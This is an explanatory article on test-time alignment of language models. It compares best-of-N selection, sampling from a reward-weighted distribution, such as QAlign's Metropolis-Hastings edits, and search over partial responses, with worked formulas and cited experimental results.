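# Sampling or search: aligning a language model's responses with a reward model at test time

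## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Test-time alignment uses a reward signal to improve a language model's responses while the model runs, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). The signal usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to give responses scores that stand in for their true quality. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the language model generates N independent responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes this method as widely used.

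Other methods score responses before they are finished, drop the unpromising ones and spend the remaining computation on the rest. Beam search, for instance, keeps a fixed number of partial responses, extends each a little, and continues with only the best-scoring ones. Such methods need more components, most importantly a model that can judge unfinished text. It is an open question whether these components improve the results enough to justify them, or whether drawing whole responses and choosing among them works as well. A well-trained language model may also need neither approach.

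### Responses and their probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along the way gives the probability of a complete response y made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

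If the three tokens of a response have next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Drawing tokens one at a time from the next-token probabilities is the same as drawing a whole response from p.

A "response" is the complete text a model writes, including any reasoning. The "final answer" is only the result inside it, such as a number. A "policy" is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The "base model" is the policy that generates the samples, before any selection. Despite its name, it may already have been trained to follow instructions.

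### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one, so reward models usually learn from such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The dataset marks the second response as preferred, but doesn't show whether the reason was its accuracy, length or caution.

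To turn such labels into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ to depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives the preferred responses in the data a high probability of winning. For each pair, it minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between rewards are meaningful.

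The reward model is usually a language model to which developers have added a small output layer. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The number is an estimate of what people would prefer, and it can be wrong. Optimising responses too strongly for this score leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

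### Scoring a whole response and scoring part of one

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) divides reward models into outcome reward models, which score the complete response, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. An ordinary reward model cannot simply be used to score individual steps. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that standard training uses only the score at the last token and ignores the output at every earlier position. The scores such a model produces partway through a response are therefore close to noise.

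Nikulkov argues that a meaningful score for unfinished text would be the reward expected at the end, given the text so far. That expectation averages over all the ways the text might continue, so it depends on which policy continues it. For example, the opening lines of a difficult proof may deserve a high score if a strong model will finish the proof, but a low one if a weak model will. When the base model continues the text, the function that gives this expectation is called a value function, whether the expectation is of the reward itself or of a weight computed from it.

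Many process reward models are trained to predict something of this kind. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) define the score of a partial solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. Developers can't observe that probability directly, so they estimate it by having a language model complete the same partial solution several times and counting the successes. The dataset that Li and colleagues train on uses 16 completions per partial solution, so 12 correct ones give a label of 0.75. Another 16 completions from the same point might give 10 successes or 14, so the training labels are noisy.

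Other process reward models learn from a judgement on each step. In the version Lambert describes, each step is labelled correct, neutral or incorrect, and the label need not reflect whether the solution is on the right path. For example, a step can be valid algebra but not help solve the problem. Both kinds are called process reward models, but only the kind that predicts success can identify which partial solutions are worth continuing in a search.

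### The objective and its solution

If a reward model were a perfect measure of quality, a system could simply look for the response with the highest reward. Because it is imperfect, the standard objective rewards a high score and charges for moving away from the base model. For a policy q, a base model p and a given prompt, it reads:

J(q) = average reward of responses drawn from q − β · KL(q ‖ p)

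KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is the average of the logarithm of q(y|x) / p(y|x) over responses y drawn from q. It is zero when the two policies are identical, grows when q often produces responses that p would rarely produce, and is infinite if q produces anything that p never would. The penalty helps preserve what the base model already does well. It also keeps the policy from drifting to unusual responses where, as Liu and colleagues warn, it may exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

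The constant β, which some papers write as α or τ, sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the base model. A large β keeps the policy near the base model, and as β approaches zero only the reward matters.

One policy achieves the highest possible value of J, and there is a formula for it:

π(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the reward-weighted distribution. It multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and π as what one should believe after seeing it.

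The proof that π is the optimum takes two steps. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/p(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the objective and collecting terms gives:

J(q) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ π)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals π. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore observes that doing well on this objective is the same task as sampling accurately from π.

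A made-up case with only three possible responses shows the formula at work.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Probability under π, β = 1 | Probability under π, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

With β = 1, the base model has a J of 0.35. A policy that always returned C would get the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of about 3, for a J of about −1. The reward-weighted distribution has an average reward of 0.81 and a penalty of 0.25, so its J is 0.56. With β = 0.25, always returning C gives a J of 1.25, almost the same as the optimum of 1.27. How much it matters whether a system samples from π or picks the response with the highest reward therefore depends on β, and the choice of β should depend on how much one trusts the reward model.

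### Why nobody can compute Z

Z is easy to add up for three responses, but for a real language model the sum runs over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of just 100 tokens, and each would need its own probability and score. Z is also different for every prompt.

Z is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses drawn from the base model, so it can be estimated by sampling, but a few rare responses may supply most of the total. In the example with β = 0.25, Z is about 163, and response C accounts for 149 of that. Ten draws from the base model miss C about 60% of the time, and the estimate then cannot exceed 55. The estimate can be far worse on real prompts, where good responses may be much rarer than one in twenty. Researchers use the word coverage for the probability that the base model gives to good responses.

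A system can't avoid the sum by adjusting one token at a time, either. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a reward that is a sum of token-level rewards. Drawing the next token with the right probability requires weighting it by its own reward and by a correction for everything that could follow it. Computing the correction exactly means summing over all continuations, which is as hard as computing Z. Omitting it favours tokens with high immediate reward, regardless of what follows them. An exact value function would supply the correction, but Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing one is typically intractable too. Every practical method is therefore an approximation.

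### Two meanings of "search"

The literature uses "search" in two senses, and the title of Faria and Smith's paper uses the less common one. They count best-of-N among "search-based methods" because it picks the response with the highest reward. They contrast it with sampling from π, a target distribution that stays the same however much computation one uses. Liu and colleagues also call best-of-N a Monte Carlo search, meaning a search by random draws.

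Most papers treat best-of-N as sampling and keep "search" for methods that work on partial responses. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, classify best-of-N as a parallel method and discuss beam search and tree search separately as "step-level search". *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) also separates beam search from "sampling-based methods", which it says include best-of-N and majority vote (returning the most common final answer among the samples).

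Some papers mix the terms "sampling" and "search". *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs using Reinforced Learning* (Pan et al., 2025) lists best-of-N under "search strategies" in one chapter and under "sampling" in the next. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) classes it as parallel sampling and adds that one can think of it as a global search. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) uses the term "sampling-based search".

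The confusion arises because methods differ in two separate ways: whether they score whole responses or partial ones, and whether they seek the highest reward or sample from a target distribution. All four combinations exist. Rejection sampling draws a whole response from the base model, keeps it with a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β), and otherwise draws again. QAlign, Faria and Smith's method, repeatedly rewrites the latter part of a complete response and accepts or rejects the result. VGB, the method of Rohatgi and colleagues, randomly adds and erases pieces of an unfinished response, guided by scores for partial text.

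| | Aims at the highest reward | Aims at the reward-weighted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Scores whole responses | best-of-N | rejection sampling, QAlign |
| Scores partial responses | beam search | VGB |

Faria and Smith classify best-of-N as search and VGB as sampling, but the more common usage is the reverse. From here on, "search" has the more common meaning of extending, scoring and pruning unfinished responses.

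### Three comparisons and four positions

The question "Can sampling replace search?" therefore breaks down into three comparisons. One is between selecting among whole responses and searching over partial ones. Selection depends on the base model happening to produce a good response, which takes about a million draws on average if such responses have a probability of one in a million. Search can find one sooner by building on good beginnings, provided that they can be identified.

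A second comparison is between sampling from a distribution and maximising a reward. The two are nearly the same when β is small, as in the three-response example. The argument for keeping β larger is that the reward model can be wrong.

Test-time methods are also an alternative to training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a policy against a reward model, optimizes the same objective J and therefore has the same optimum π. It changes the weights once for all prompts, and the trained policy then needs only a single draw to produce a response. Test-time methods leave the weights unchanged and repeat their computation for every prompt.

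There are four main positions on these comparisons. Supporters of best-of-N hold that drawing many complete responses and keeping the best is enough, and that it needs only a base model and a reward model. Those who favour the reward-weighted distribution want extra computation to bring the output closer to a fixed target, because pushing ever harder for the highest score also exploits the reward model's mistakes. Supporters of search over partial responses argue that good complete responses can be too rare to turn up by chance, so a system should use its computation to extend promising beginnings. Advocates of training would build the reward into the policy, so that one ordinary response is already good.

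## The case for drawing many responses and keeping the best

According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-N and other parallel sampling methods are appealing because they are simple and work with existing models without further training. Welleck and colleagues note that methods of this kind often treat the language model as a black box that takes in a prompt and returns text, so a developer can use best-of-N on a model whose weights another company keeps private. Best-of-N also doesn't require anyone to build a process reward model or a value function.

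Because the N responses are independent, a system with enough hardware can generate them all at once, and the user waits about as long as the slowest response takes, plus scoring time. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, add that many samples from one prompt can cost less than the same number of separate chat requests. A chat service has to reply quickly, which can leave hardware underused. A batch of samples can use the hardware fully and share the work of processing the prompt.

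### How many draws a good response takes

Suppose the base model produces a good response with probability p. A single draw fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so:

P(at least one good response in N draws) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each response has a probability p = 0.01 of being good, the chance of getting at least one good response is 63% with N = 100 draws and 95% with N = 300. A system that keeps drawing until a good response appears needs 1/p draws on average, which is 100 here. A developer who fixes the number of draws in advance needs about 3/p for a 95% chance of a good response, and about 4.6/p for 99%.

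Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the same 1/p for a variant called rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses one at a time until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. Here p is the probability that a response from the base model does so. They conclude that rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for a given amount of computation, while best-of-N raises it more for a given distance from the base model.

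The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average p for a whole set of prompts is far too optimistic. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example using 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, solves an average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct response for 96% of them. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. More draws help most on prompts where the model succeeds occasionally.

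### How far the winner moves from the base model

Two more formulas describe how selection changes the output. The first gives the win rate, the probability that the reward model scores the best-of-N response higher than a single fresh response from the base model. Suppose N + 1 responses are drawn and one is set aside as the fresh one. If rewards never tie, each response is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the fresh one has it with probability 1/(N + 1) and best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that N/(N + 1) is an upper limit when ties are possible and count as half a win.

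The second formula gives the KL divergence from the base model. Let u be the share of the base model's probability that lies on responses with the same reward as a given response or a lower one. For an ordinary draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that no single response has much probability. For the best of N draws, u is the largest of N such numbers, and its density is N·uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners:

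KL = log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N for the winner. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers used it as if it were exact for every model. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Even if best-of-N returned the better one every time, the divergence would be only log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the formula grows without limit as N increases.

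For N = 16, the win rate is 16/17, or 94.1%, and the divergence is at most ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For N = 1,000, the win rate is 99.9% and the divergence is at most 5.91 nats. In the earlier example with three possible responses, best-of-16 returns the best response (base probability 0.05) 56% of the time, the middle one (0.25) 44% of the time, and the worst (0.70) almost never. Ties are common with so few responses, so the win rate is 91% and the divergence 1.58 nats, both below their limits.

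Supporters consider this a good trade-off because a modest N wins nearly every comparison, while the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Sriraman and Block prove that a well-chosen N makes best-of-N optimal for win rate under certain conditions. But N/(N + 1) is the win rate according to the reward model, not true quality.

### Having a good response and picking it

A system returns a good response only if one is among the samples and the selector picks it. Brown and colleagues measured these two conditions separately. They drew up to 10,000 responses per problem on mathematics and programming tasks, and made 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub. Their main measure was the share of problems with at least one correct response among N. They call this coverage, but its other common name, pass@N, is clearer because "coverage" can also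 mean the probability that a base model assigns to good responses.

Pass@N rose steadily on nearly every task, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in samples. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system scored 43%. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with 10,000 samples. MATH is graded only on the final answer, so some of that increase may come from lucky guesses.

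The software results depend on each project's own test suite, which decides which attempts count as correct and so serves as a perfect selector. MATH has no such tests, so Brown and colleagues tried majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. As the number of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct grew from 100 to 10,000, pass@N rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the selector that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

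Correct responses would be hard to pick out if most of them reached the right answer by luck after nonsensical reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read 105 solutions with correct final answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely solved, so a better selector would have sound solutions to find.

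Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the generation-verification gap as pass@N minus the share of problems for which the system returns a correct response. Iyengar gives a formula that shows why more sampling may not close it. Suppose the selector accepts a correct response with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns one of the accepted responses at random. Then:

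P(returned response is correct) = (t·p / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = t·p + f·(1 − p)

The first factor is the share of accepted responses that are correct, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the selector accepts at least one response, which approaches 1 as N grows. Suppose p = 0.01 and the selector accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones. With 300 draws, at least one correct response is present 95% of the time. But however many responses it draws, the system can return a correct one at most 15% of the time, because wrong responses greatly outnumber correct ones. If the selector accepts only 0.1% of wrong responses, this limit rises to 90%.

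Best-of-N returns the response with the highest score, so the best accuracy it can reach depends on how many of the highest-scoring responses are correct. A reward model that ranks mediocre responses poorly against one another can still select well if it gives its top scores to correct responses.

### When the model checks its own responses

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* provides some of the best evidence that a selector can still pick good responses when the number of samples is large. The researchers, at Google and UC Berkeley, used no separate reward model. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 200 responses per question, at a high temperature to make them more varied, and then checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the response as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged it correct or incorrect. A response's score was the average of these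 judgments. When the three best responses scored within 5% of one another and their final answers differed, the model compared each pair 100 times, looking at the points where they diverged. The response that won the most pairings became the output.

The researchers tested the method on an exam from AIME, a US mathematics competition, on MATH, and on two parts of LiveBench, a benchmark that includes competition mathematics and logic puzzles. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. It includes o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, for comparison.

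| Method | AIME (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Self-verification over 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one response | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the one-question lead over o1-preview on AIME means little. The lead over majority vote is more convincing, especially on LiveBench Reasoning, where it is 22 questions. Self-verification did slightly worse than majority vote on the olympiad questions in LiveBench Math. The researchers attribute this to the questions' unusual design.

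On one AIME problem, self-verification identified a correct answer that majority vote missed. Of the 200 responses, 124 gave the final answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Majority vote returned 1, and drawing more samples would only have made that outcome more certain. Self-verification gave the correct response a score of 0.98, against 0.76 for the best-scoring wrong answer. Drawing the correct response at all took some luck. If the model finds the right answer once in 200 tries on average, a batch of 200 misses it 37% of the time.

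The researchers also found that larger pools made verification easier, even though every extra response is another chance for the checker to accept a mistake. To separate this effect from the rise in pass@N, they looked only at questions with at least one correct response. They left out questions that majority vote already got right and those the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. Accuracy on the remaining questions increased with the number of responses, while the number of checks per response stayed fixed. The researchers call this implicit scaling. They argue that correct responses differ in how carefully they are written, so a larger pool is more likely to contain one whose reasoning is easy to verify. This is consistent with Iyengar's result for the highest-scoring response, that extra samples help a selector if the top scores go mostly to correct responses but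 can hurt it if convincing mistakes score just as high.

Scoring responses separately didn't always beat majority vote. On MATH, self-verification solved 457 problems without pairwise comparisons, three fewer than majority vote, and 467 with them. The top three responses had an average score of nearly 90%, so there was little difference between their scores. When two responses are compared, the model can look for an error where they disagree.

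Checking each of 200 responses 50 times takes about 130 million tokens per question, which cost $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak responses after ten checks cut this to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced it to $12. With Flash, the method still solved 7 of the AIME questions, but its score on MATH fell to 456, below that of majority vote.

### Better selectors since 2024

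Self-checking works less well with some other models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. A single response was correct 68.4% of the time on average, and majority vote reached 72.2%. Their self-verification baseline was correct only 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than a single response despite the extra computation.

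Their own method, Weaver, combines the scores of 33 reward models and language models acting as judges. Simply averaging the scores lets poor judges weaken the result. Weaver instead turns the scores into yes-or-no votes, removes the least useful judges, and weights the remaining votes by each judge's reliability, which it estimates from the pattern of agreement among them. The method needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. Weaver returned a correct response 87.7% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%, so Weaver fell 4.2 points short, compared with 19.7 for majority vote. The researchers also trained a model of 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept almost all of the accuracy and cut the computation for scoring by more than 99%.

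This is a large improvement on the selectors of 2024, but it may not carry over to every set of questions. Iyengar tested the combined Weaver scores on responses from an older Llama model. On 500 MATH problems, picking the highest-scoring response gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% from language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method gave about 43%, which was worse than asking one randomly chosen judge once.

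Asking more judges also has limits, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to the MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference on MATH, though it improved results on GPQA by as much as 4.8 points. Iyengar therefore recommends testing the selector on a small labelled sample before deciding how much compute to use for generating responses and how much for checking them.

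### Use by developers

AI companies use parallel sampling too. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the equivalent of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model. Claude reached 84.8% on GPQA, and its score kept improving with more samples after majority vote had levelled off. Anthropic did not offer this method in its product at the time.

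Cursor, which makes a code editor, has built selection into its product. Since version 2.2, released in late 2025, users can run several coding agents on the same task and have the system evaluate the solutions. Once all the agents have finished, it recommends one solution and adds a comment explaining the choice. Users can still see the other agents' work and disagree, so a bad selection does less harm than it would if the system returned only the winner.

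In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. This could be best-of-N, but a system can also merge parallel attempts into a new response.

### The price of rare responses

Supporters of best-of-N accept that it takes a lot of computation when good responses are rare. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every text some probability would eventually solve every problem with unlimited samples, but that the method is practical only if a feasible number of samples is enough. In their tests, eight Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters solved no problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, in 10,000 tries each.

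Best-of-N needs many more draws on long tasks. If each step of a solution has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-step solution is entirely right about once in 1,250 draws, and a 40-step solution about once in 1.6 million. Best-of-N starts from the beginning on every draw, even if an earlier draw got the first 39 steps right.

The selector also has to be more accurate when correct responses are rare. A selector that accepts 90% of correct responses and 0.1% of wrong ones will pick a correct response at most 90% of the time if one response in a hundred is correct. If only one in ten thousand is correct, that limit falls to 8%, and drawing more responses cannot raise it.

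## The case for sampling in proportion to reward

In best-of-N, raising N increases computation and also makes the system choose a more extreme response. Faria and Smith argue for separating these two effects. Under their approach, a developer first chooses β, which fixes the reward-weighted distribution π as the target. Extra computation then only brings the output closer to π. In a later summary of the work, Faria describes the reward model as a guide for sampling, not something to maximise.

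Faria and Smith also see two advantages of test-time alignment over training. A trained policy uses one set of weights for every prompt, so it is a compromise between prompts, while a test-time method can approximate π separately for each one. A developer can also switch to a different reward model for another user or task without retraining.

Best-of-N has no fixed target, but Faria and Smith work out roughly which β it corresponds to at each N. In the simplest case, the rewards of the base model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The output of best-of-N then resembles π with:

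β ≈ σ / (a − (log log N + 2.53) / (2a)), where a = √(2 log N)

The formula gives about 0.52σ for N = 32 and 0.32σ for N = 1,024. It matches the typical reward of the response that best-of-N selects but not the spread of rewards, which narrows for best-of-N as N grows and stays the same for π. Even so, a larger N has much the same effect as a smaller β.

### Four responses, one of them overrated

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and the third is the best. The reward model scores the first three accurately but gives the highest score to the fourth, which is bad.

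| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 (best) | Response 4 (overrated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% |
| Best of 4 | 6% | 35% | 55% | 4% |
| Best of 100 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| Best of 1,000 | 0% | 0% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| π with β = 2 | 31% | 30% | 32% | 7.5% |
| π with β = 1 | 12% | 19% | 33% | 35% |

As the budget grows, best-of-N becomes almost certain to return the bad response. A draw from π with β = 2 returns it 7.5% of the time, however large the budget. This rises to 35% with β = 1 and 94% with β = 0.5, so the fixed target protects against the reward model's mistake only if β is large enough.

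A small N also protects against it. Best-of-4 returns the best response more often than π with β = 2, and the bad one less often. A developer who knew to stop at four draws would not need the reward-weighted distribution. Best-of-N and a sampler for π each have one setting to choose, N or β, but adding computation changes that setting only in best-of-N.

### Approaching the target with independent draws

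The simplest way to approach π is to change the last step of best-of-N. The system draws n responses as before, but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the result approaches π as n grows. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence between the two is at most:

KL(π ‖ output) ≤ sinh²(1/(2β)) / n

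The function sinh grows exponentially, so the guarantee depends heavily on β. To bring the bound down to 0.01, a system needs 28 draws with β = 1, but about 550,000 with β = 0.1. A small β puts most of π's probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the system must draw those responses before it can pick them. As with best-of-N, the system generates every response from scratch and doesn't use the better ones it has already found to guide later draws.

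### How QAlign edits a response

Faria and Smith's QAlign keeps a current response and repeatedly proposes changes to it. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes a sequence of random changes, called a chain, and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that makes the chain settle on a chosen distribution. QAlign uses a standard rule, Metropolis-Hastings.

The way it edits text comes from machine translation. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) designed *QUEST* to produce varied, high-quality translations without relying too heavily on an automatic quality score that can be wrong. Earlier samplers changed one token at a time, but QUEST rewrites everything after a random position. In a comparison of the two kinds of edit using 25,000 candidates for one test sentence, single-token changes almost always lowered the score, while about half of the rewritten endings raised it.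 With two 7-billion-parameter translation models, QUEST gave a better combination of quality and variety than ordinary sampling in six of eight settings, according to a second metric that had not guided the sampling.

QAlign applies the same edit to general prompts and uses a reward model in place of the translation score:

1. Draw a complete response from the base model and score it.
2. Pick a position in the current response, with every position equally likely.
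3. Keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending.
4. Score the new response and accept it with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × L_old/L_new), where L is the length in tokens.
5. If the system accepts the new response, make it the current one. Otherwise keep the old one and count it again. Then go back to step 2.

Suppose the current response has 200 tokens and the new one has 250 tokens and a reward lower by 0.3. With β = 0.5, the reward factor is exp(−0.6) = 0.55 and the length factor is 200/250 = 0.8, so the system accepts the change with probability 0.44. The method differs from a search for the highest reward because it accepts some changes for the worse.

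### Why the model's probabilities cancel

Metropolis-Hastings accepts a change with a probability that depends on two ratios. One compares how probable the two responses are under the target. The other compares how likely the system is to propose the change back and the change forward:

acceptance = min(1, π(new)/π(old) × q(old | new)/q(new | old))

In the first ratio, the unknown constant Z appears above and below and cancels. So does the probability of the text that the two responses share, which leaves:

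π(new)/π(old) = exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × p(new ending)/p(old ending)

Here p is the base model's probability of an ending, given the shared beginning. To propose the new response, the system has to pick the right position, with probability 1/L_old, and then write the new ending. To get back, it has to pick the same position in the new response, with probability 1/L_new, and write the old ending:

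q(old | new)/q(new | old) = (L_old/L_new) × p(old ending)/p(new ending)

When the two ratios are multiplied, the probabilities of the endings cancel, and only the rewards and the lengths remain.

The four responses show why this rule leads to π. Suppose that the base model rewrites the whole response every time, so the length factor drops out, and that β = 2. A chain that has settled spends 31.6% of its time at response 3. From there it proposes response 4 with probability 1% and always accepts, so 0.316% of all steps go from 3 to 4. It spends 7.46% of its time at response 4, where it proposes response 3 with probability 19% and accepts with probability exp(−3/2), or 22%, so 0.316% of all steps also go from 4 to 3. Steps between every other pair balance in the same way, so the proportions stay the same.

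Because the probabilities cancel, QAlign needs only the text and its rewards. It could run on a company's private model if the service lets users supply the beginning of a response for the model to continue. Faria and Smith tested it only on models with public weights. The probabilities cancel only if the base model itself writes the new endings. If a different model proposed the edits, or the same model did so with a special revision prompt, the system would need both sets of probabilities.

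Each edit rewrites half of the response on average, so a chain of 1,024 responses of 300 tokens each requires generating about 154,000 tokens, compared with about 307,000 for the same number of independent responses.

However, to change the opening of a response, the system must also replace everything after it, and it rarely accepts such a large change once the current response scores well. Faria and colleagues found that accepted edits cluster near the end of the text, especially when β is small, and that a chain can get stuck on one response. QUEST also did worse on longer passages, though they suspect that the quality score contributed more to this than the chain did. The comparison with training covers whether such chains get close to π in a practical number of steps.

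### From a chain to one answer

A chain yields many responses, but a user wants one. For questions with a short final answer, Faria and Smith take a majority vote over the chain. For open-ended text they use a more general rule, called minimum Bayes risk, which returns the response that is most similar on average to all the others:

chosen response = the y in the chain with the highest average of u(y, y′) over all y′ in the chain

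The function u measures similarity. If it is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as majority vote. For open-ended text, u is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share.

A single draw from π has a fixed chance of returning the overrated response, but as the chain grows, a vote over its final answers becomes nearly certain either to return that response or to avoid it. Suppose each of the four responses above has a different final answer. With β = 2, response 3 makes up 31.6% of a long chain and response 1 makes up 30.6%, so the best response narrowly wins the vote. With β = 1, the overrated response has the largest share, 35%, and wins instead. The winner changes at a β of about 1.02. Voting often works better on real questions than in this example, because correct responses share a final answer while incorrect ones tend to have different answers.

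Weighted majority voting is the rival method that uses independent draws. The system draws N responses from the base model and gives each one a weight in the vote:

weight of response i = exp(rᵢ/β) / (sum of exp(rⱼ/β) over all N responses)

Statisticians call this importance weighting. It corrects for drawing from the base model instead of π, and with unlimited samples it gives the same winner as a vote over a chain that has converged to π. With limited samples, a few responses can dominate the vote. If β = 0.5 and one response has a reward 5 points above the rest, its weight is about 22,000 times that of each other response, so it outweighs 1,023 others combined. The weighted vote then returns the same answer as best-of-N.

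### A test with a specialised reward model

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on school mathematics, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a reward model from the same Llama model on 64 pairs of its own solutions per problem, using the known answers to choose the pairs. They gave each method 4,096 solutions per problem and set β to 1.

On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as computation grew, while majority vote soon stopped improving. Best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a time before its error rate began to rise. Weighted voting did well at first but fell behind at larger compute budgets. Overall, QAlign improved accuracy by 35% relative to a single response.

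The second benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses. The reward model was less reliable on these problems, probably because it had learned patterns specific to GSM8K. This hurt best-of-N and weighted voting most. With enough computation, QAlign matched majority vote but did not beat it.

Faria and Smith see this as evidence that QAlign tolerates a poor reward model, which is fair, since QAlign did no worse than a majority vote. But it did no better either, even though it ran the reward model thousands of times per problem. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists GSM-Symbolic among the benchmarks where QAlign beats majority vote. Their NeurIPS 2025 abstract leaves this benchmark out.

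### A test with a general reward model

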